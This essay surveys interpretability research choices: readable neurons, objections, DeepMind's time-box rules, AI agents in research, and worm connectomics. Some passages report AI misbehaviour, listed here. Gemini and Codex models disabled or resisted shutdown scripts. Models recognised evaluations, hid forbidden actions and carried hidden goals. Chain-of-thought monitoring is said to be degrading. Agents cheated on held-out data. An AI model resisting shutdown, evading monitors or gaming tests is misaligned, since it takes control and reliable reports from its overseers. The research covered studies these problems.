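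But that network isn't the one the Circuits project left unfinished. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers came out messy again. He followed some of the neurons that were hardest to interpret through training and found that they grew into neighbouring concepts, not arbitrary ones. This is evidence about why the old network is messy, but nobody has yet explained that network's last layer neuron by neuron.

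The team also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 neurons. Cammarata reportedly cut it to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If superposition were the normal response to a shortage, those ten neurons should have filled up with unrelated features. Instead, all ten were readable, and one did the work of ten separate curve detectors. This is an unusually direct test of whether the toy model applies to a real network, but curves at neighbouring angles are closely related, and the toy networks of 2022 could also merge features that tended to occur together when space was short. A more demanding test would shrink a late layer, where the network has to handle unrelated things such as dogs, cars and teapots.

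There is evidence on the other side from the same early layers. The Circuits project had found curve detectors for some angles but not for others. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that sparse autoencoders found additional curve detectors, which filled some of these gaps, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Cammarata suspects that much of what sparse autoencoders find is a product of the method. Both sides make claims about the same few hundred neurons, so someone should be able to settle the dispute.

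### Neurons in language models

Cammarata explains most of the remaining odd neurons by recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts out detecting one thing and comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

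The neurons he studied in language models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. His team doesn't yet understand the other 2–4% or so.

These percentages depend on which weak responses the auditor counts as separate jobs. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also make mistakes, and one reported an unrelated job for this neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says he included a single score partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

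The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has more demanding tests. Goodfire published it on 10 November, and Cammarata is one of its five authors. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has groups of neurons called experts and uses only a few of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word.

They first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the role they played in the model's computation. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

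Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict the neuron's behavior. It could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles text that activates the neuron. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, even the overly broad description "American states" would probably score well. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a merely plausible description.

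In related work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", although the inputs alone would suggest that the neuron is polysemantic.

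In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because it doesn't count neurons that contribute one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model misstate a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

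*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results are better evidence for returning to neurons than any percentage of neurons judged readable, because they don't depend on what counts as a neuron having one job.

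### The objections

One researcher online called Cammarata's essay a major moment in scientific history, but several of his colleagues in the field were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their reactions, which MIT Technology Review collected.

Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier. He doesn't defend the methods that Cammarata wants to replace, either. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), on his website, he describes writing a song that mocks sparse autoencoders in one verse and his own side's methods in the next. His criticism that the essay is a hunch was fairer in October than it is now, because the two November studies have added experiments. It still applies to the historical claim that superposition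 was never the cause of the mess in InceptionV1.

Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. ARC could describe what five neurons do in its 432-parameter network but couldn't predict how often the network would be wrong. ARC's researchers want to infer the chance of a catastrophic failure from a model's structure, without having seen an example. A list of neurons with correct labels doesn't provide that estimate.

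An outside test suggests how much is left to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's paper. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Someone who understood every neuron in the largest model would still have to explain how 286,000 of them work together to produce one token. The model that Goodfire chose also looks better than most. Goodfire's 92.2% figure left out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 8%.

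Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Recursive generalization shows why this matters. If a neuron can grow from yellow flowers to round yellow objects, to dogs in flower fields and then to broccoli, as in an example that 高 retells, a patient researcher could probably connect almost any two things. The explanation is useful only if the intermediate steps really appeared during training, in that order. Cammarata says he has watched this happen, and other researchers could check it with copies of a network saved during training.

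A high share of readable neurons also needs to be compared with a baseline. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues did include comparisons with random directions in the model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that such results depend on the text researchers choose to study. People want interpretability largely for situations nobody anticipated, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

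Superposition could also exist elsewhere in the same models, even if their neurons are readable. The layers of a language model communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream, which many researchers think carries more concepts than it has dimensions.

Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This partly answers Hilton's objection, though the essay's title makes a stronger claim than his reply does.

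Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that models can be understood. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that its chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Goodfire had also promoted the opposite approach. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* introduced Goodfire's founder as someone whose team had disentangled superposition. Shone and Dunlap had no such product to promote, which makes their agreement on the main point more valuable.

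### What should the team have decided in 2020?

On the harshest reading of this history, researchers substituted a theory for unfinished work. They had one famous neuron, one circuit and a layer they couldn't read. They used superposition to treat these as evidence that reading neurons was the wrong approach, when they could have recorded them as open problems. The 2022 toy model then made the theory look much better supported than it was, because it showed that superposition could occur but didn't test whether it occurred in InceptionV1.

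The obvious defence of leaving InceptionV1 unfinished is that better tools and newer architectures had to come first. The 99–100% figure comes from an architecture that the team didn't have in 2020, and the original architecture still produces messy late layers. In a 2023 project, Cammarata could interpret almost nothing. A team that spent 2020 to 2023 on InceptionV1's last layer would probably have made little progress.

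This is a good defence of the decision to stop, but not of the reason the field gave for it. The idea that the network stores the car feature among dog neurons implies that a later part of the network recovers it. The researchers had all the weights, and they already knew how to trace connections and switch parts off. They could have looked for that later part, or for a second circuit of the same kind, before treating the first one as the standard example. They could also have checked what suppresses neuron 55. None of this needed a new architecture, although AI agents now make such checks much faster.

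The one-prize model of search shows why the reason for stopping matters. In this model, a researcher should keep working as long as the chance that a project is tractable is at least c/(λV). Suppose a week of work takes effort worth 1 (c), readable late layers would be worth 20 (V), and the tools of 2020 gave a breakthrough rate of 0.05 per week (λ). The threshold is then 100%, so even an optimist should have stopped. If better tools raise the rate to 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%. Someone who stopped in 2020 while still giving the project a 30% chance should now resume. Someone who had accepted superposition, and so put the chance at 5%, should wait until the rate reaches 1 per week.

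In 2020, the team would have done better to abandon the last layer but leave the question open, and to write down what would justify another attempt. Better visualisation was already a natural candidate. According to 高, Cammarata noticed that each improvement in visualisation since the first such images in 2009 had made some messy-looking neurons clearer. The team could have committed to re-examining the same sample of late neurons after each new tool or major architecture. That might have taken a few days each time, and a series of failures would have been much stronger evidence for superposition than a single circuit.

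It might also have led to an earlier return to neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) provided descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By automated measures, these were about as good as a human expert's, and a small model could produce them cheaply. They weren't perfect. For example, the description of the neuron that adds "John" doesn't mention the name. But tools for describing neurons in bulk were available two years before Cammarata's essay, so the wait for better tools can explain only part of the delay.

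## How working teams decide: time boxes, proxy tasks and changes of direction

The people who left InceptionV1 unfinished could have committed to returning to it on a set date or after a particular event. Some research teams now publish similar rules, though mostly about when to leave a project. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has written several.

### Explore, understand, distil

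In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) draws on his experience of supervising more than 20 papers to divide a project into stages. Once researchers have chosen a problem, they explore it, test hypotheses about it (which he calls "understanding"), and distil their findings into a write-up. Each stage has a different aim, so researchers need a different way to judge its progress.

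| Stage | Aim | Question to keep asking | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Gain information | Am I learning enough for the time I spend? | You can write down a specific hypothesis and know what evidence would test it |
| Understand | Find evidence for and against the hypothesis | What am I learning, and is it relevant? | You are fairly convinced that it is true or false |
| Distil | Reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims | What could I be missing? | The evidence would persuade a sceptical reader |

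In Nanda's experience, junior researchers often get stuck because they think they are in the second stage when they are still in the first. They expect to have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they don't. But a researcher who has spent a week plotting a toy model's activations without forming a hypothesis may be doing fine. A week without learning anything is a worse sign, and even then Nanda would first try different plots and experiments.

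Researchers often discover while writing that an experiment is missing or that they never quite understood their own result, and they have to return to an earlier stage. A researcher who declares a network understood before writing anything down has skipped one of the easier tests of that understanding.

Nanda is stricter with newcomers. He tells them to spend at most a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on tiny projects of one to five days each. After that, they should work in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, they should review how it went and change to another project unless the current one is going very well. Most people instead continue unless something has gone badly wrong.

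His reason is that some research skills take longer to learn than others. A beginner who writes buggy code finds out within minutes or hours, but learning when to give up on a project takes weeks, and learning to choose good problems takes months. Someone who works in two-week sprints for half a year decides 13 times whether to continue, while someone who spends the half-year on one network may decide only once. So beginners have a reason to prefer breadth even when finishing a network would produce better science, though that reason gets weaker as they gain experience.

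### A sprint on Othello

Nanda's best-known sprint took a few days in early 2023 and built on work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on the board game Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li and colleagues had trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, to see whether it kept track of the board. They tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. A more complicated probe could read the colour of the disc on each square, but a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of that activity, did badly. This was awkward for interpretability, because many methods assume that networks store concepts in a form that a weighted sum can read.

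Nanda found that the network did store the board in that form, but from the point of view of the player about to move. For each disc, let m be +1 if it belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

colour of the disc = m × t,

where +1 means black and −1 means white. A weighted sum can't multiply m by t, so a linear probe for colour fails, while a linear probe for m works. Nanda then changed m inside the network, and its predicted moves changed as if the disc had switched owners.

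He published the result with a list of open questions. Later that year, he, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg confirmed it with more thorough experiments and found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped.

The sprint hadn't explained how the network works out the state of the board. In 2024, a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that it seems to rely on a large collection of local rules, each covering a few squares in a particular situation. They found no short, general algorithm. This is consistent with Nanda's result, but it suggests that a network can have a simple representation of the board even if it computes that representation in a complicated way, which readers could easily have missed.

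Stopping after a few days did little harm in this case, because the main finding held up and other people took up the rest. But the sprint had an unusually good start. Li and colleagues had already published the network and a clearly stated puzzle, so Nanda was close to a testable hypothesis on the first day. ARC's researchers had no such puzzle for their 432-parameter network, so a sprint of the same length would probably have achieved much less.

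### Two weeks, then a proxy task

Google DeepMind's post of December 2025 turns similar habits into rules for a whole team. In what it calls a focused project, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and a proxy task before they start. An exploratory project begins with curiosity instead, and the two-week time box is meant for these projects:

1. Start in a setting where useful results seem likely.
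2. Set the length of the exploration in advance.
3. Every few days, ask what the main idea is and whether the project has turned into a rabbit hole.
4. At the end, look for a proxy task on which the findings make a difference, ideally with help from someone outside the project.
5. If there isn't one, move on. One extension is acceptable, as long as it also has a fixed length.

For example, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They compared the model before and after this training, and the two versions mostly made similar predictions about how a text would continue. The biggest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the earlier version was decent at reconsidering too, so perhaps it could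 already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. They tested this with a proxy task that they thought of only after exploring. They had the earlier version write the answers and used the later one only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the later version's advantage.

A proxy task can be much simpler than this. The team accepts any prediction that a certain change will have a certain effect, if it isn't purely about interpretability concepts. Switching off neuron A in the network that finds the larger of two numbers would be a good test of whether the explanation is true. It wouldn't show that the explanation matters, so the team also wants a link to a larger goal.

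This is harder for toy models. The team doesn't count them, or even GPT-2 small, as settings where useful results are likely, because a researcher may study quirks that don't carry over to modern systems. The team still thinks great projects on toy models are possible, but expects them to have a more convincing goal and proxy task. The Othello result, which the same post lists among the field's unexpected discoveries, would have had to meet this higher standard.

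The rule is also less strict than it sounds. In an appendix, the team says that people can treat the two weeks as a check-in and continue if they have ideas or see signs of progress, as long as they consciously decide to. It also approves of spending two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then trying another approach to it. Because the limit applies to each approach, someone could study a single toy model for a year without breaking the rule.

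The post's worked examples are fairly weak evidence that the rule works. They show that good work can fit the rule, but they are all projects that produced something, and the team describes several of them as "stylised". The team doesn't say how many projects it dropped after two weeks, so nobody can estimate how many of those would have succeeded with more time.

One of the team's cases also shows the risk of stopping at the first adequate answer. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction had priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, and the team stopped there without examining the model's internal activity. Palisade, another research group, later found that some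 of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with that instruction. DeepMind's explanation may be right for Gemini, but researchers still have to check each model separately to learn whether apparent misbehaviour has an innocent cause.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic worked more loosely. According to DeepMind's post, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but less helpful during the research. One project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. Eventually they found a single direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to the character. This led to a concrete test of whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate. A two-week time box, extended once by the same length, would have given them only four weeks.

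DeepMind's team considers this a fair exception because Lindsey's group had very good judgement about what to pursue and early access to new models, where there is a lot to find. A newcomer with a toy model has neither advantage, but toy-model experiments take minutes, so a newcomer can run far more of them in two weeks.

### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

In 2025 the team applied the same reasoning to its largest project and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, after six months in which it had learned little from better reconstruction scores. Bushnaq had pointed out one problem with such scores in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). Bushnaq estimated that replacing a model's internal activity at a single layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually left the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of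 the computing power.

Papers often made the damage from a sparse autoencoder look small by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activity it reconstructs. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the autoencoder, and rises to 10 with the activity deleted. By this measure the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss, even though training a model from 2.4 down to 2.0 can be very expensive. Leo Gao agreed that such figures were misleadingly high. Nanda replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

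His team then tried sparse autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. One later study found sparse autoencoders better at detecting personal information, though not when the text was only in English. Results were also poor for unlearning, or making a model forget something. When Anthropic tried to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, sparse autoencoders did no better than a pattern derived from one pair of prompts.

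They did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a signal for whether a model has information about a person it is asked about. The team therefore still considers them useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

The team got an answer from these tests that it hadn't got from months of better scores. But most of the tests used tasks where people already knew what to look for and could collect examples of it, and a discovery tool helps least with those. Sparse autoencoders would have looked better if the team had chosen mainly discovery tasks, so the choice of proxy task can determine much of the result.

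The team has broader doubts about explaining large models completely. Besides superposition, it mentions backup parts that take over when researchers switch something off, and the extra complexity of long conversations and tool use. If Cammarata is right that most neurons can be read directly, superposition is a much smaller obstacle than the team thought in 2025, but the other two remain.

### Why Anthropic's team moved away from full explanation

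Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by splitting them into understandable components and describing how they work together. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's team had asked only that research be useful within about ten years.

Two of the reasons concern what Anthropic needs now. First, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and this is becoming less dependable. Besides the change in Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what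 the model was "thinking" when it acted.

The other reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to reach, while translating its internal activity into words works well enough that Anthropic builds monitors on it. Lindsey adds that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a language model receives a piece of internal activity and describes it in words. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activity. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, although the descriptions did become more informative over time. During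 an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

This tool is also trained on a reconstruction score, a kind of measure from which DeepMind's team had learned little. But Anthropic judged the result by whether it helped auditors. An auditor who reads one of the tool's descriptions learns something about what the model is representing at that moment, but little about how the model computes it.

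Most of Lindsey's reasons apply to a company that releases large models and has to deal with the incidents. They apply less to an academic or independent researcher with a toy model, who has no production system to monitor. They also don't show that a full explanation is impossible.

The change also affects DeepMind's argument about what the next researcher to join the field should do. In 2025, DeepMind's team thought that this person should do pragmatic work because too few people were doing it. A second prominent team has since moved in the same direction, so pragmatic work is now less neglected and ambitious work is more neglected. Someone who accepted the argument in 2025 could now reasonably conclude that the next researcher should do ambitious work.

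### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao published his case for complete understanding four days after DeepMind's post. His main argument is that safety methods which work for unknown reasons may fail without warning. This is also an argument against the two-week rule, because a finding that helps with a proxy task on today's models might stop helping on the next generation, and a researcher who moves on as soon as it helps won't know why it did. Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback, because researchers can use strict tests of faithfulness to find out when they are wrong.

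ARC gets feedback by comparing its estimates with sampling results. In its work on a circuit of logic gates, the last few observations explained almost everything, so a team that used a two-week time box to check for signs of progress might well have stopped just before making them.

DeepMind's team concedes that it can't rule out ambitious work succeeding with more time, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. They agree that some people should pursue basic science, but expect it to attract too many because researchers enjoy it.

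Richard Ngo, in a comment on the post, objected to asking in advance how research will pay off. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theories they hadn't yet invented, and that a demand for results within ten years might have kept them from trying. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious, incremental work. Both could be right, since a few breakthroughs might be worth more than everything else put together. Neither gave data for interpretability. Newton and Darwin are also poor evidence on their own, because people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing don't become famous.

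Their disagreement matters for toy models because the average value of a dropped project depends on who is right. A team loses little by dropping slow projects if most of the value in interpretability comes from many modest results. But if it comes from two or three discoveries that look unpromising for months, a two-week rule could remove most of the value, even if the team still has many small successes.

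### When a proxy task stops tracking its goal

A proxy task can also mislead a team that follows every other part of the rule. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise for it. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss every model that deceives strategically.

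This can happen without any visible sign. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were a proxy for how it would behave in real use, and the model had learned to recognise them. The repair could be flawed too, because the pattern that researchers subtracted might have contained something related to bad behaviour. Subtracting it would then have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

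Another proxy task was too easy. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. They had access to a set of documents that included some of those used to instil the goal. A few were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. A model that acquired a hidden goal by accident wouldn't come with such documents.

The team's remedy is to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy when it no longer fits. This depends on somebody noticing the mismatch. Ngo worries that a whole project can drift in this way. For instance, a project to stop models from behaving differently under test might, without anyone deciding to change it, turn into one that produces evidence to convince politicians and company leaders.

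Ambitious researchers have the same problem, because a faithfulness score is also a proxy. Toy models have an advantage here that counts for little under DeepMind's rule. In a network that plays Othello, researchers know the true state of the board at every move, so they can check whether a tool with a good score has found it. Karvonen and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders trained on Othello and chess networks. Researchers can therefore use a toy model to test the proxies themselves, but they need to understand it more completely than a two-week exploration usually allows.

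### What AI agents do to the cost of finishing

These rules are mainly meant to save researchers' time, and AI agents are making some of the work take researchers much less time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. The model under test only described the experiments, and a second model, the same one in every run, coded and ran them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each of the eight AI research tasks had a limit of 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

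If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how much computing time each run used. By that measure, models have improved at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months. They now reach a given score much sooner in a run, but their final scores are rising more slowly. If the same holds in interpretability, agents will speed up the first 80% of an explanation well before they speed up the last 20%.

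Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, and they gave every participant the problem. Some toy-model work fits this description, such as ARC's challenge, which has a numerical target and very quick experiments. Deciding whether a network is understood at all doesn't fit, because researchers haven't agreed on how to score it.

Some direct evidence also comes from interpretability. Tigges and colleagues' agents could write and test descriptions of individual neurons, which is slow, repetitive work for a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their translation tool and a deliberately misaligned model to investigate from start to finish, and these agents did better than the baselines. Cammarata expects researchers to test explanations of neurons and circuits with very large numbers of such experiments. So agents can already cover far more of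 a network than people could, but none of these studies shows an agent fully explaining a network that people had given up on.

Agents can also produce wrong explanations cheaply, and somebody has to find the mistakes, as with the AI-written account of ARC's network whose accuracy figure matched the sampled one too closely. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for cheating in every run and confirmed each flagged case by hand. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking results, though the auditor found no cheating in the official submissions of the newest models. A toy-model team would need similar checks, and the agents' low price doesn't include the time spent on them.

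Running experiments faster doesn't automatically favour finishing, because it speeds up the next project too. In the foraging model from earlier, where switching projects takes a week, a researcher should leave a network after gaining 51% of the insight. If agents make both the analysis and the switching ten times faster, that share stays at 51%. If they speed up only the analysis, it rises to 84%. The best stopping point therefore depends heavily on whether agents are also good at choosing what to study next.

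So far, models seem to be worse than researchers at choosing what to research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and *TASTE* estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both studies measure agreement with human choices, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also have scored badly.

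If agents do most of the analysis but people still have to choose the next network, teams should complete more of the analysis of each network than they used to, in shorter time boxes. In the foraging example, the best time to leave falls from 2.2 weeks to about four days, assuming somebody can check the agents' explanation within those four days.

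## What the study of small nervous systems shows about completeness

If AI agents make it easy to examine every neuron in a toy model, researchers will have to decide how useful a complete examination is. Neuroscientists have faced a similar question since John White and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of an entire nervous system in 1986, and they have had time to find out what it can explain.

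### Mapping every connection in a worm

The diagram describes *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. The biologist Sydney Brenner chose it in the 1960s partly because its nervous system was small enough to map completely. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), Brenner's group cut worms into thousands of extremely thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and followed each neuron from one photograph to the next. White built a computer system for the tracing, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, and he and Eileen Southgate ended up doing the work by hand with coloured pens. The project took 15 years. The finished diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and 600 gap junctions, where current flows directly between two neurons.

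The work on movement produced results quickly. From the shapes and connections of the motor neurons, the group guessed that one set drives the worm forwards and another drives it backwards, and they confirmed this by killing each set with a laser. They used the same method to find the neurons that sense light touch, killing likely candidates and showing that the worm no longer reacted to a stroke with an eyebrow hair. Touch neurons in the tail connect to the circuit for moving forwards and those in the head to the circuit for moving backwards, so the worm moves away from whatever touches it. By 2013, researchers had found that more than 60% of the worm's neuron types play a role in some behaviour.

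Part of the evidence came from *Ascaris*, a parasite of pigs that grows to 10 cm and has motor neurons corresponding to those of *C. elegans*. Tony Stretton, a former colleague of Brenner's, recorded from these neurons and showed that they drive the muscles. More work on *C. elegans* could not have provided this evidence in the 1980s, because the worm was too small for electrical recordings.

### What the wiring left out

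The touch circuit also shows that a wiring diagram alone doesn't reveal which connections matter most. The touch neurons in the tail make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but the worm needs only one of those classes to respond to touch. The touch neurons reach it through just two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. In the head, two synapses out of 58 provide the key link. The connections with the most synapses in this circuit were not the most important ones, and most early guesses about how signals travel through the circuit were wrong.

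An electron microscope can't show how strong a connection is, and often can't show whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. A single neuron can also have opposite effects on behaviour. The chemical synapses of a sensory neuron called ADL make the worm avoid a certain pheromone, while ADL's gap junctions encourage the worm to gather with others. The worm also has more than 100 neuropeptides, substances that can drift to neurons not connected to the one that released them. Nearly four decades after the map, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) still described the circuits behind the worm's behaviour as incompletely known.

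In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals travel between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow when active. They held each worm still and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, either directly or through other neurons.

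They then predicted these responses from the wiring diagram, using standard assumptions for what the diagram doesn't show. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Next, they fitted the strength and sign of each known connection to the measured responses. The predictions improved but were still poor.

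Signals outside the wiring explain part of the gap. When Randi and colleagues activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, although RID has no direct connection to any of them. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, these responses were weak or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way.

The engineered worms in their experiment were much less active than ordinary ones, and wrong assumptions in the model could explain some of the disagreement. But the measured signals predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did.

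The map is a nearly complete list of connections, but it predicted one neuron's effect on another worse than a trivial guess did. A toy-model team could likewise make the mistake of choosing a measure of completeness that is easy to satisfy but has little to do with its question.

The map was still necessary for discovering its own limits, because with only a partial map, a signal that seemed to travel outside the wiring might have used a connection that nobody had traced yet. Having more than one map also helped, because it showed that the shortest routes from RID to the three types of neuron depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four worms compared.

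### Simulating the worm

Simulating the worm is an obvious test of whether researchers understand it. Asterisk's *We can must and will simulate nematode brains* reviews more than 25 years of attempts. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University built a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The team didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. In 2011, the researcher David Dalrymple planned to activate a living worm's neurons with light many thousands of times, and would have been extremely surprised if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025.

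Dalrymple's approach was reasonable. Randi and colleagues did something similar eleven years later, with tools that in 2012 either didn't exist or weren't ready. As with the last layer of InceptionV1, it was probably right to stop and then return when the tools improved.

The volunteer project OpenWorm has been running since 2011. Its *Modeling Phase Roadmap* lists a simulation of all 302 neurons and the body, covering 15 milliseconds of movement, as an achieved milestone. OpenWorm's *DD002* (2026) sets a clear standard for success, which is simulated movement within 15% of measurements from real worms. This standard covers only crawling, though, and a worm also has to find food, avoid poisons, mate and lay eggs. BAAIWorm, a more detailed simulation from 2024, is similarly limited. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour,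 not a complete copy of the nervous system.

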